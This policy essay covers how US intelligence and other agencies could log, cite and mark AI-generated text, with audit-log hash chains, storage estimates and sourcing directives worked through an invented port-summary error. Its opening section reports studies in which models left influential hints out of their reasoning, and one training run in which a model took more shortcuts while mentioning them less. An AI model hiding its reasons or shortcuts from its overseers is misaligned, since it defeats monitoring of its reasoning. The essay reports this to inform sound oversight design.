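Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Agencies should log this reasoning where they can get it, because it might explain to an investigator why the model wrote "plans." But some vendors give customers only a summary of it, and experiments have found that even the full text can leave out what drove the answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In the port example, last month's assessment could act as such a hint. The model might write "plans" because the older document did, while its reasoning discussed only the new reports.

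Those models are now well behind the best ones, but better models don't necessarily fix the problem, because training can make it worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

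An auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving much better. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the figures do not estimate how often Gemini conceals things. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

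A buyer may be unable to tell how far to trust a particular model's reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when it was released because a benchmark for this did not yet exist.

Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of what influenced an answer than of what didn't. If it mentions last month's assessment, that document probably mattered, but an investigator learns little from the lack of a mention. The investigator can test the document's influence more reliably by removing it, running the prompt many times and checking whether "plans" becomes less common. This test requires a log of the retrieved documents, and keeping that log is a better use of an agency's effort than reading the reasoning more closely.

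### Detecting a changed record

All of this assumes that nobody has changed the log since the system wrote it, but people may have reasons to. For example, a manager who championed the AI platform might edit the logged output after the port error so that it reads "has discussed moving" and includes the condition. The log would then make it look as if the AI had summarized the source accurately and the analyst had been careless.

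A hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash function turns text of any length into a short code, and a small change in the text produces a completely different code. Each new record's hash also takes in the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, record i is the new record, and h(i−1) is the hash covering all earlier records. The latest hash therefore depends on every record in the log.

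Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which take too long to work by hand, so the example below uses a toy version. Each record is a number. Multiplying the previous hash by 37, adding the record's number and keeping the last three digits gives the next hash. The chain starts from a hash of zero. The manager's edit changes record 2 from 45 to 46.

| Record | Event | Number | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
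|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyst sends the prompt | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Model returns the summary | 45, changed to 46 | 489 | 490 |
| 3 | Analyst pastes a line | 30 | 123 | 160 |
| 4 | Editor approves the draft | 8 | 559 | 928 |

If the manager changes only record 2, anyone who recalculates the chain will notice the edit, because they get 490 where the log has 489. But a manager with full control of the system can also recalculate the later hashes. The log then ends in 928 and every step is consistent, so nothing inside it reveals the change. Catching it requires comparing 928 with a copy of the original final value, 559, held by someone the manager cannot influence.

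For this reason the log's owner should not be the only holder of the latest hash. An agency could send it to its inspector general every hour. The NSC has no inspector general, but the National Archives could hold its hashes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long and does not reveal what the records contain, though someone who guessed the exact wording of a record might be able to confirm the guess. To prevent this, the system should add a random value to each record before hashing it.

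An insider can still rewrite any record added since the agency last sent the hash, so sending it more often leaves fewer records exposed. The chain also has to allow for lawful deletion. If each link uses a hash of the record rather than the record itself, the agency can delete the text when its retention period ends, keep the hash, and still verify the rest of the chain.

None of this makes the original entries true or complete. If the system recorded the wrong user or never logged the exchange, the chain preserves that mistake or gap.

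### Storage or human review?

Agencies sometimes object that keeping every prompt and output would take too much space. For text, the arithmetic is against them. Take an office of forty people who each have 60 exchanges a day, averaging 8,000 tokens including attachments, at about four bytes a token:

40 × 60 × 8,000 × 4 = 76.8 million bytes, or about 77 megabytes a day

Over 250 working days that comes to about 19 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The port prompt would be longer than average because it includes sixty reports, but even ten times the total volume would be easy to store.

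AI agents produce much more, because at each step an agent's model reads its whole context again: the instructions, the documents and the results so far. If an agent takes 1,000 steps and the log stores a 50,000-token context at each one, the result is:

1,000 × 50,000 × 4 = 200 million bytes, or 200 megabytes for one run

If all forty people started ten such runs a day, the office would generate 80 gigabytes daily and 20 terabytes a year. A single large hard drive can hold that, although backups and search indexes would multiply the storage needed. Most of that data is repetition. If each step adds only 500 new tokens and the software stores just those, the same run takes about two megabytes.

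Images and video are an exception, since one satellite image can take up more space than a day of the office's text. The log can instead contain a reference to a fixed copy in the imagery archive, along with the copy's hash.

Reading the log is far harder than storing it. The office's 19.2 million tokens a day are about 14.4 million words, which would take 960 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Checking the work of forty people would therefore take 120 people working eight-hour days. Even a random 1% sample, 24 exchanges a day, would take one person more than nine hours to read. If one exchange in 200 contained a serious error, the office would produce twelve such errors a day, and the sample would include one about every eight days.

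Human review is by far the main limit, which is a reason to design the log to help answer later questions rather than count on anyone reading it as it grows. An investigator who already knows which exchange produced the sentence about the port could read that exchange in 24 minutes if it were of average length. Without links from the finished text back to the log, the investigator would have to search thousands of exchanges.

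Agencies will probably have other models screen their logs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) covered a similar use in its August 2026 logging guidance for civilian agencies that use AI to spot intrusions. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA treats an AI system's output as "derived data" and not as an authoritative record of events. CISA tells agencies to preserve the link between the original and the derived version, with enough detail to support "review, reproduction, and challenge of the result." The guidance concerns security alerts, but the principle applies equally to intelligence summaries.

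### What federal audit rules already require

Federal rules on audit logs are extensive but aimed mainly at intruders and misuse. The main catalog of controls is Special Publication 800-53 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST released the current version, 5.2.0, in August 2025 and presented it mainly as an update on software patches (NIST 2025). FedRAMP approves cloud services for federal use, and its *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces the logging controls and marks which ones each FedRAMP baseline includes.

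AU-3, the control on content, requires six facts about each event: its type, time, location, source and outcome, and the identities involved. An entry stating that an analyst's account sent a request to a model at 9:14 and got a response would meet this requirement without including the prompt or the output. The two stricter FedRAMP baselines, Class C and Class D, also require additional information in each entry, but each organization chooses what to add, so the entry may still omit the text. AU-14, which no FedRAMP baseline includes, covers recording the content of a user's session, which comes much closer to what an investigator of the port error would need.

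Protection against tampering also varies by baseline. Every baseline requires agencies to guard logs against unauthorized changes, but only Class D, the baseline with the most controls, requires cryptographic protection and storage on a separate system. None requires two people to approve a deletion. AU-11, the retention control, lets each organization decide how long to keep its logs.

By law, authorities other than NIST set the standards for national-security systems. The Committee on National Security Systems applies NIST's catalog to them through its Instruction 1253, with its own selection of controls. A classified AI platform may therefore have stricter logging than FedRAMP requires, but an agency's choices for a particular system are usually not public. NIST has also begun adapting the controls for AI. In early 2026 it was taking comments on an outline for predictive AI, which forecasts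 or classifies rather than drafting text.

The Pentagon has a more specific rule for its central log servers, which must keep the identity of the device that produced each record and bind it to the record "using cryptographic means," according to STIG Viewer's *The Central Log Server must be configured to retain the identity* (2026). This makes a record's origin harder to forge. But a server may run several models for hundreds of people, so the device's identity alone may not show which model or person was involved.

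Retention periods for civilian agencies changed in 2026. *M-21-31*, a 2021 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), had required agencies to keep most logs in active storage for 12 months and in cheaper storage for another 18. The Government Accountability Office found that 20 of 23 agencies had not reached the top logging level by the August 2023 deadline, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026).

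The budget office's director withdrew that memorandum on May 22, 2026. Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, said that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The replacement, M-26-14, requires logs to be searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, but its scoring table requires only three searchable months at the "Advanced" level that agencies must reach by about July 2027.

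The failure of the 2021 rule is weak evidence against keeping AI logs, because that rule covered network traffic and events from every device an agency owned. A log of what forty people asked a model is tiny by comparison and has a much clearer use.

M-26-14 requires agencies to hash their logs regularly at the Advanced level, but it does not mention a chain or an outside holder, so an insider who controlled the log could change a record and hash it again. The memorandum also does not apply to national-security systems, or to Pentagon and intelligence systems whose compromise would badly damage those agencies' work, so it almost certainly does not cover the CIA's analytic platforms. For the civilian systems it covers, the one-year period is only a minimum for cybersecurity. Vought notes that records schedules, which set how long an agency must keep each type of record, may require a longer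 one. Under the National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether a prompt counts as a record depends on how the agency uses it.

ODNI's ICD 505 contains the most relevant duties for the intelligence agencies. Each agency must periodically audit its AI for performance and compliance, and its own personnel must be able to verify the results, but the directive does not require an outside auditor. It also lets the chief AI officer decide what goes into the central model registry. A registry entry could help an investigator learn what "version 4.1" was, but only if the log of the exchange recorded that version. The traceability duty comes closest to the PROV graph, but the directive does not specify whether an agency must trace individual sentences or only whole documents. The duty applies only as far as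 practicable, so an agency that bought an unsuitable platform can cite that platform as a reason for not complying.

Earlier guidance was more precise about information on Americans. AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024) reproduces interim rules that government lawyers issued in October 2024 for intelligence agencies' use of large AI models. Under these rules, agencies only had to explore ways of marking information about Americans that a model returns, precisely enough to trace it "to the model and activity used to generate the information." That marking would be close to sentence-level provenance. The rules relied on the AI framework that the White House has since rescinded, so they may no longer apply.

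Under the same guidance, an agency should presume that it has "collected" information from a model if it did not already hold that information and someone copies, saves or uses it. Collected information is subject to privacy rules on keeping and sharing it. A full log saves every output automatically, including the ones an analyst glanced at and closed. The guidance does not mention automatic logs, so a cautious agency lawyer could read it as a reason to keep fewer outputs.

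## How should an intelligence report cite an AI system?

Readers of a finished assessment see its endnotes but not the log, which stays inside the agency that made it. The rules for those endnotes came from a failure that did not involve AI.

### From the Iraq estimate to the sourcing rules

In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. The estimate's claim that Iraq had mobile biological-weapons laboratories rested largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. His reports reached Washington through German intelligence, and he later admitted lying. A policymaker reading the estimate could not easily tell how much of it depended on him.

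Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act required ODNI to assign someone to ensure that finished assessments were timely, objective and free of political considerations, and followed proper tradecraft (McMahon, 2024, *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*). The first ICD 203, on analytic standards, came out in June 2007, according to FAS's *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*. The first ICD 206, on sourcing, followed in October. Both current versions date from January 2015, though ODNI has since made small amendments to ICD 203.

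ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains nine tradecraft standards. The first requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of "underlying sources, data, and methodologies." Others require them to keep reported information separate from their own assumptions and judgments, and to express likelihood in fixed terms, such as "unlikely" for 20 to 45% and "likely" for 55 to 80%.

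A faulty summary can push an analyst onto the wrong term. Suppose the analyst in the port example puts the chance that the border talks fail at 40%. If they fail, the analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that the air-defense batteries move, and if they succeed, none. The overall chance is:

0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28, or 28%

That counts as "unlikely." If a model drops the condition about the talks, only the 70% remains, which counts as "likely," and the analyst would mislead the reader despite applying the scale correctly.

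### What ICD 206 requires

ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, applies to the types of assessment that agencies place on a central list, but not to decision papers written by the NSC staff.

The directive's basic unit is the source reference citation, a numbered endnote. An assessment needs one whenever the text cites a source directly or a judgment depends on a source. The endnote has to identify the source precisely enough for a reader with the right access to find it. The directive also allows appended reference citations for material that gives background but supports no particular judgment.

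A source descriptor is a short statement of what makes a source more or less reliable, such as whether the person had direct access to the information. When analysts cite an intelligence report, they must take the descriptor from the report itself and must mark and explain any substantial change. An analyst who uses a model can easily break this rule without knowing it. If the model shortens "heard this from a colleague on the general staff" to "a source with access to the general staff" and the analyst pastes the phrase, the source sounds more reliable than it did in the original report.

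A source summary statement assesses the sources as a group, including which ones matter most to the key judgments and which corroborate or contradict each other. ICD 206 strongly encourages these statements but doesn't require them. They would be especially useful for an assessment that began as a machine summary, because a reader can't tell from the summary whether sixty reports agreed or only one of the sixty was about the subject.

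The directive also tells analysts to cite the "most original source" that gives the information in a form they can use. For the port sentence, that is clearly the case officer's report, not the model's summary. But if a computer-vision system counts vehicles in 40,000 satellite images, its output may be the most original usable source, because no analyst can use the images directly and no earlier document contains the count.

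When an assessment cites a source that changes or that the agency doesn't systematically store, ICD 206 requires the agency to preserve a record of it for at least a year. The directive gives "a chat session transcript" as an example. In 2015 this presumably meant a conversation between people, but the phrase also fits an exchange with a chatbot. If an assessment's judgments have a stated period of validity, the agency keeps the source information for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. Other laws can set different limits. The assessment itself is a document of record, and the directive gives no date after which an agency may discard it.

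The one-year duty to keep sources is too short for reviews like the one behind the CIA's 2026 retractions, and it applies only to sources that the assessment cites. An analyst who follows the rule on original sources will cite the case officer's report rather than the exchange with the model, so ICD 206 doesn't require anyone to keep the exchange. Following the rule can therefore leave less evidence of what the model did than citing the model would.

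### The 2024 standard for citing AI

ICD 206 allows ODNI to cover new kinds of source in separate standards. One of these, Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01, deals with citing public information, commercial information and open-source intelligence, and it covers AI. ODNI signed it on December 2, 2024. It replaced a 2017 standard that was not public, Federal News Network reported. The earlier version did not mention AI, according to a guide to the standard that Pangea Research wrote for open-source investigators.

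Pangea Research describes the new rule as treating an AI tool like any other source, so the citation must contain enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. A blog post by Ervin Zubic, *ICS 206–01*, lists what analysts should document:

- the name of the tool
- its measured performance
- where its training data came from
- the model version and relevant settings

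These fields suit some kinds of AI better than others. Zubic gives precision and recall as examples of performance measures, and both work well for a system that detects objects. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. If a system flags 50 objects as missile launchers, 40 of them really are launchers, and it misses another 20, then:

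precision = 40 ÷ 50 = 80%

recall = 40 ÷ 60 = 67%

A summary is harder to score. An agency would first have to decide what counts as an error, such as a dropped condition or a strengthened verb, and then check a sample of summaries by hand. An analyst may also have nothing to enter in the training-data field, because companies that sell general-purpose models disclose little about their training data. This gap matters less for a summary, since the reader mainly needs to know which reports the model received.

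The standard's own example of a source descriptor for generative AI is simpler than this list. Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces the example, which names an imaginary platform, TalkXYZ, and gives the full prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing and its history with citations from National Geographic. Printing the prompt is good practice because a reader can see what the user asked for and left out. But a source descriptor is supposed to explain how credible the source is, and a prompt doesn't do that. A reader of this example would not learn whether the National Geographic articles exist or whether anyone had opened them.

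ICS 206-01 also has a rule for data that reaches an analyst through an intermediary. According to Pangea Research, the citation should show who created the original data, where it is hosted, and any "enrichments or changes" made along the way. The rule was meant for commercial data platforms, but it also fits AI summaries well. A summary is a changed version of somebody else's report, so the reader needs to know whose report it was and how it was changed.

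The standard probably doesn't cover the port example. Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer who trains open-source analysts, told Federal News Network that it "applies to all source analysis," meaning assessments that combine secret and public material. But its subject is public and commercial information. That includes a model's summary of sixty news articles, but probably not a summary that a model writes on a classified network from sixty clandestine reports, unless the output of a licensed commercial model itself counts as commercial information. The rules for citing AI are thus clearest for the least sensitive material. In *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, GovCIO Media & Research quotes Jason Barrett, the intelligence community's open-source executive, calling the standard "the first of several updates" to come.

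### A sample endnote

The invented endnote below applies both sets of rules to the model's line about the port. The first eight fields come from ICD 206. The rest make up the ninth element it requires, the source descriptor, with the AI details added.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Marking of the endnote | Secret |
| Originator | CIA regional analysis office; a language model generated the text |
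| Identifier | AI log entry 2026-118204, first output |
| Title | Machine summary of sixty reports on Country A's armed forces (Secret) |
| Date | October 14, 2026, 9:14 a.m. |
| Page | Line 12 |
| Classification of the information used | Secret |
| Classification of the whole source | Top Secret, because of two of the attached reports |
| Descriptor: basis | One report, number 31 of the sixty. Its source heard from a colleague that the general staff had discussed the move if border talks failed |
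| Descriptor: tool | Model version 4.1, with the platform's standard instructions and settings |
| Descriptor: prompt | "Summarize the attached reports on the armed forces." |
| Descriptor: performance | In the agency's own test, 6 of 200 summaries dropped a condition |
| Descriptor: human check | The analyst compared the line with report 31 and changed "plans to move" to "has discussed moving" |

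The entry for the basis is the most valuable one, because to write it the analyst has to find and open the report behind the line. The condition missing from the line is then hard to overlook. In the port example, nobody opened the report. Having to fill in the endnote would have prevented the error before any reader saw it.

With the identifier, the analyst doesn't have to list sixty attachments. ICD 206 also tells agencies to avoid "exhaustive source listings." But the identifier works only while the log exists. If the agency keeps the assessment permanently and deletes the log after a year, the endnote will cite a record that no longer exists.

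An endnote this long takes time to write, and an analyst with thirty of them will start copying the descriptor from one to the next. Software could fill in the version, date, prompt, settings and test results from the log, so a person would only need to fill in the basis and the human check.

Once the analyst has found report 31, however, it is better to cite the report than the model's summary, which is no longer evidence for anything. Whether the assessment should still mention the model depends on what kind of thing the model is.

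### Source, method or author?

If the model is a source, the assessment needs an endnote for it and a descriptor of its reliability, and the agency must preserve the output for at least a year. Pangea Research defends treating the model as a source by comparing its training data to a human source's access, its accuracy rate to the source's reliability, and its known failures to the source's limitations.

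The analogy between an AI system and a human source fails for summaries. A human source's access is contact with events, such as a meeting of the general staff. A model that summarizes sixty reports has no contact with the events beyond those reports, so its training data is not access in this sense. The analogy works better when an analyst asks a model a question without attaching documents and it answers from its training. The model then acts like a source, but one that can't explain where its information came from. The analyst should use such an answer as a lead to a document and then cite the document.

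If the model is a method, ICD 203's first tradecraft standard applies, because it covers "methodologies" as well as sources. Gerald McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst who wrote his paper as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, considers the word broad enough to include a note on what role, if any, an AI tool played in an assessment. Treating the model as a method means describing what it did, how the analyst checked it and how often it makes mistakes. But ICD 203 doesn't specify a format for the description, and it has no preservation rule. Under ICD 206, the description could go in an appended reference citation, which can note the use of an "analytic technique." That would work for a model that helped an analyst search for background reading, but not for the port summary, because these citations are only for material that doesn't affect a specific judgment. A source summary statement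 could hold the description instead.

Academic style guides disagree about whom to credit as the author of AI-generated text. The Modern Language Association tells writers not to treat an AI tool as an author, according to UBC Library. The American Psychological Association recommends crediting the company that created the model, according to USask Library. In a student essay the difference is mostly a matter of form, but the author of an intelligence assessment has to answer for it. Naming the vendor would misplace that responsibility, because the vendor may never have seen the prompt and can't defend the judgment to a policymaker. Under the intelligence agencies' AI directive, analysts are already accountable for analysis they derive from AI, which is hard to reconcile with treating the model as an author.

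A model that summarizes, translates or rewords existing reports is a method, so the endnote should cite those reports and a separate line should describe what the model did. When a model's output contains information that no underlying document contains, such as a vehicle count or a pattern across thousands of messages, the output is a source and needs its own endnote. The report should never name a model as its author.

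Some uses of AI are too minor to mention. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Citation Guide* lets writers use generative AI without disclosure to do things like find grammar errors or synonyms, as long as they use it like other tools that "do not introduce phrases or ideas into your work." Intelligence agencies could adopt the same test, but it requires judgment. For example, half of the port error was replacing "discussed" with "plans," which looks like a choice between synonyms.

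### How one report can look like two

An assessment that cites both a case officer's report and an AI model's summary of it has two endnotes for one piece of evidence. A reader may take the second as confirmation of the first. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. It long predates AI, and usually happened when two agencies passed on the same source's story under different titles.

The effect on a judgment can be large. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 25% chance that the general staff has decided to move the batteries, which is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that a report like the case officer's is three times as likely to arrive if the decision is real as it is otherwise. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by three:

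(1 ÷ 3) × 3 = 1, or odds of 1 to 1, which is 50%

If the analyst then counts the summary as another independent report, the same step happens again:

1 × 3 = 3, or odds of 3 to 1, which is 75%

In the terms of ICD 203, the judgment has moved from "roughly even chance" to "likely" without any new information.

AI makes it more common for one report to look like several independent ones. AI summaries take little effort to produce, so a single report may appear in a dozen of them. Each summary uses different wording, which hides the common origin from readers and from software that looks for duplicate text. The finished assessment also goes into a database, where a model may later retrieve it alongside the original report and present the two as agreeing. A second agency's model can do the same with its own summaries. By then, even the analysts may not know that all of these documents are based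 on one conversation between two people abroad.

ICD 206's preference for the most original source is a good defense when people follow it, because both endnotes would then cite report 31 and the duplication would be obvious. Software could enforce it by tracing each citation through the provenance links to the original report, then counting the distinct reports. An assessment with thirty endnotes but only four underlying reports should trigger a warning. Even this count can overstate the number of independent sources, because two reports may come from the same person. Only the officers who handle the sources may know that, and they may be unwilling to share it widely.

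A model may also make the opposite error and merge reports of the same plan from two independent sources into one line with one citation. The reader then sees less support than there is, and nobody notices if one of the sources later turns out to be a fabricator.

### Citations that a model supplies

Many AI systems attach citations to their sentences. McMahon treats this as a basic requirement for intelligence work, since an analyst has to be able to check each sentence against the original source. The Modern Language Association likewise advises writers to vet any sources an AI tool cites.

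These citations can fail in three ways. The cited document may not exist. Restricting the system to a fixed set of reports and having software check every report number largely prevents this. The document may exist but be about something else, which an analyst will usually notice on opening it. The hardest failure to catch is when the document is on the right subject but supports only a weaker claim. Report 31 doesn't support the word "plans," but a citation to it looks correct because the report is about air-defense batteries and the port. The citation also meets ICD 206's requirement that a source's relevance be "clearly apparent." ICD 203 sets a stricter test, requiring relevant intelligence and coherent reasoning to support every judgment effectively.

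An agency that measures citation accuracy has to choose between two figures that sound alike. One is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. The other is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Suppose a summary has 20 sentences and 25 citations. A checker finds that 22 of the citations support their sentences, but that only 16 of the sentences have full support, because some citations cover just half of a claim and one sentence has no citation at all. Then:

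citations that support their sentence = 22 ÷ 25 = 88%

sentences with full support = 16 ÷ 20 = 80%

A vendor could truthfully advertise the 88%. The analyst needs the second figure, because one sentence in five goes beyond its evidence.

Even a high score leaves much to check. If each citation has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent of each other, the chance that all the citations in a 20-endnote assessment are right is:

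0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%

About two in three such assessments would contain at least one bad citation. Reducing that to one in ten would require each citation to have about a 99.5% chance of being correct.

Scores from public tests may not carry over to intelligence reporting. News articles and encyclopedia entries mostly state facts outright, while clandestine reports are full of conditions and secondhand accounts, details that summaries tend to lose. An agency should therefore test the system on its own reporting and repeat the test whenever the model version changes. The sample also needs to be large enough, because if 5 of 100 checked citations are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

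An analyst can realistically check every citation in a single assessment. At three minutes each, 25 citations take 75 minutes, probably less time than reading sixty reports closely. Checking citations finds claims the reports don't support, but it won't find an important report that the model left out, because the summary doesn't cite it.

### McMahon's proposal and the present text of ICD 203

In June 2024, McMahon proposed adding a passage on generative AI to ICD 203's standard on objectivity. Analysts using AI would have to "rely on their own, independent judgment" in writing an assessment and be able to explain their reasoning, the evidence for it and their confidence in it. Their use of AI would also have to follow the intelligence community's ethics framework and their agency's policies.

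McMahon reached this proposal by working out what a tool would need to do to meet two of the nine tradecraft standards. One requirement was that it report facts without characterizing them unless asked to. If a surveillance team writes that a suspect ran red lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should include those details and not just say that the suspect drove "evasively." The model in the port example failed this requirement because "plans" characterizes what the source reported. McMahon did not test a real tool against these requirements. He recommended that the agencies set up a working group to study AI's effect on the standards, and that they imagine future intelligence failures involving AI so they can prevent them.

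The proposal would make the port analyst responsible for defending the judgment if challenged, but it wouldn't require the assessment to mention the model, so a reader would be no better informed. McMahon was cautious about going further because analysts may not know when or how an AI tool produced the findings they rely on. Agencies already use AI to sort and search huge quantities of data, and he considered a statement about AI use in those conditions "uncertain at best." His wording therefore covers the analyst's assessments and judgments but not the earlier data processing.

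His caveat is a serious objection to any rule that relies on analysts to report AI use. If a model translated the case officer's source material before the report joined the queue, the analyst in the port example could sign an honest statement that disclosed the summary but omitted the translation. The remedy is to make whoever runs the AI at each step responsible for reporting its use. A translation system could add a line to the report's source description. Under ICD 206, analysts are already supposed to take descriptors from the source document, so they could copy that line into the endnote without investigating.

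ICD 203 has changed little since it was signed in 2015, and none of the changes concern AI. An amendment that McMahon dates to December 2022 dealt with the official who hears complaints about biased analysis. A later one requires agencies to train analysts in the standards every year. The text with both amendments does not include McMahon's passage or mention AI. ODNI's public list of directives carried a notice that its policies were under review "for compliance with Executive direction." The page is now an archive, so it would not show a more recent revision.

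The accountability rule in the January 2025 AI directive separately achieved part of what he wanted. Practitioners still haven't settled how to cite AI systems. In May 2026 an article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, called for urgently modernizing analytic tradecraft to keep up with AI. Another piece there listed "How should AI-assisted analysis be sourced and validated?" among the questions that had recently gone from theoretical to practical.

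## How should machine-drafted text be marked in reports and decision papers?

An assessment can rely heavily on an AI model that none of its endnotes cite. ICD 505, ODNI's AI directive for the intelligence agencies, has a separate rule for such cases. It requires agencies to inform recipients, "such as through a watermark," when data they receive was "produced or substantially influenced by" the agencies' AI. "Watermark" probably means a visible notice here, since a signal that only software can read would not inform an official reading a printed page.

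Agencies may leave out the notice when operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. Some exceptions are easy to justify, such as when a notice that a model translated intercepted calls in a rare dialect would reveal that the agency can process that dialect. But the directive does not specify who may invoke an exception or require the agency to record its use. Readers of an unmarked report therefore cannot tell whether AI played no part or the agency withheld the notice. If agencies logged each exception, with the reason and the approving official, an inspector general could at least find out.

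The rule also does not cover AI that a department supplies to an intelligence office within it, as long as the office does not use the AI for intelligence purposes and the AI runs outside the intelligence agencies' networks. For example, if an Army intelligence office drafted a budget memo on the Pentagon's general chatbot, the directive would not apply.

### What counts as substantial influence?

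ICD 505 doesn't define "substantially influenced," so each agency must set its own threshold. Correcting spelling clearly falls below it. DeLaCerda (2024), in *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing*, exempts spelling and grammar checkers because a person still makes the decision. The European Commission's July 2026 guidelines on AI transparency draw a similar line. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), the guidelines treat fixing grammar as standard editing, but summarizing a text as changing its substance. One "improve writing" button can do both. A model asked to tidy the port sentence might change "has discussed moving" to "plans to move," so an agency should base its decision on how the text changed, whatever the tool is called.

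Translation is well above the threshold because the model produces the text, choosing every English word. If the original verb can mean either "consider" or "plan," picking one is an analytic choice that a reader who doesn't know the original language cannot see.

A summary that the analyst later rewrites is the hardest case. In the port example, hardly any of the model's wording survived, but the belief that a plan existed came from the model. It makes more sense to ask whether the analyst would have written something different after seeing an accurate summary than to count the surviving words, which would give the wrong answer here. The analyst almost certainly would have written something different.

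People are poor judges of what influenced their own reasoning, so agencies need a rule that is easier to apply. One option is to treat the model's influence as substantial whenever an analyst relied on its summary without opening the underlying reports. An analyst who opened a report and wrote from it would not need to label the resulting sentence, even though the model influenced which report the analyst read.

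A key judgment that the model drafts also needs a notice, even after heavy editing, because the first draft usually determines what the judgment is about. The need is less clear when an analyst reaches a conclusion alone and asks the model only to word it. The log would help identify such cases, since the prompt would already contain the conclusion.

### Where to put the notice

A notice on the whole document is easy to add but gives the reader very little to act on. If a model drafted one sentence in a forty-sentence assessment, the reader can't tell which one and has equal reason to doubt all forty. The notice is also lost when somebody copies even half a sentence into a decision paper.

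Marks on each paragraph are more precise, and US officials are used to them. Each paragraph of a classified document starts with a mark such as (S), for Secret, which staff must carry over when they reuse the text. An AI mark could go in the same brackets, with different letters for translation, summary and drafting. However, a paragraph often mixes a model's sentences with an analyst's, and the letter wouldn't show whether anyone had checked the result.

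A written statement can do that. DeLaCerda, an Air Force lawyer writing in a journal of Air University, the service's center for professional education, proposed three requirements for official documents:

- a prominent notice that the writer used generative AI
- a certification that the generated text is accurate
- a citation for each generated passage

This follows an example from the courts, where lawyers had filed briefs citing cases that an AI had invented. A federal judge in Texas responded by requiring lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human would check any AI-generated text against legal databases. DeLaCerda would let writers keep AI-generated information only if they could find an outside source to verify it.

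The proposed certification reads "verified as accurate by a human." DeLaCerda chose "a human" over "the author" because in the military a staff officer often drafts what somebody more senior signs. That wording is realistic, but it doesn't identify anyone the reader can contact. "Accurate" is also the wrong word for much intelligence writing. An analyst can verify that a sentence matches the report behind it, but can't verify in October that batteries will move in November.

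A better certification names a person and describes the check. For the port decision paper, it might read:

> A language model summarized the sixty reports behind paragraph 3 and suggested options B and C. J. Rivera compared paragraph 3 with report 31 on October 14. Nobody has checked the rest of the summary.

The last sentence is the most useful to an official and the one staff will be most tempted to leave out. Agencies that conceal their analysts' names could print an employee number instead. Certification can become a formality, like any signature, but a false statement about a specific check is easier to expose than one that a document is accurate.

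In June 2026 a researcher at the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, proposed going further by requiring analysts to separate the AI's contributions from their own and describe their prompts. Describing the prompts is the stronger half of the proposal. For example, the prompt "Why is the country reinforcing the port?" assumes the answer to the question that the analyst was supposed to investigate, so a reader who saw it would be suspicious of the result.

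Separating the model's contributions from the analyst's is harder, partly because, according to the researcher, generative AI affects how analysts frame a problem before they write anything and each time they return to it. If that is right, a page with the model's sentences in one color and the analyst's in another would understate the model's role. Marking who wrote which words is still worthwhile, as long as readers don't assume the unmarked sentences are free of AI influence.

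For most papers, a three-sentence statement of this kind plus marks on the paragraphs that support key judgments would be enough. The full prompts can stay in the log.

### Do any rules cover decision papers outside the intelligence agencies?

Public guidance covers some military papers. The Department of the Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) tells users that they "should label any document" they created wholly or partly with generative AI, which includes decision memoranda. The U.S. Marine Corps' *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is slightly firmer and makes users "responsible for labeling" such documents. Both let users decide whether to add a citation as well. Neither specifies what the label should contain or what happens to it when another office reuses the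 text.

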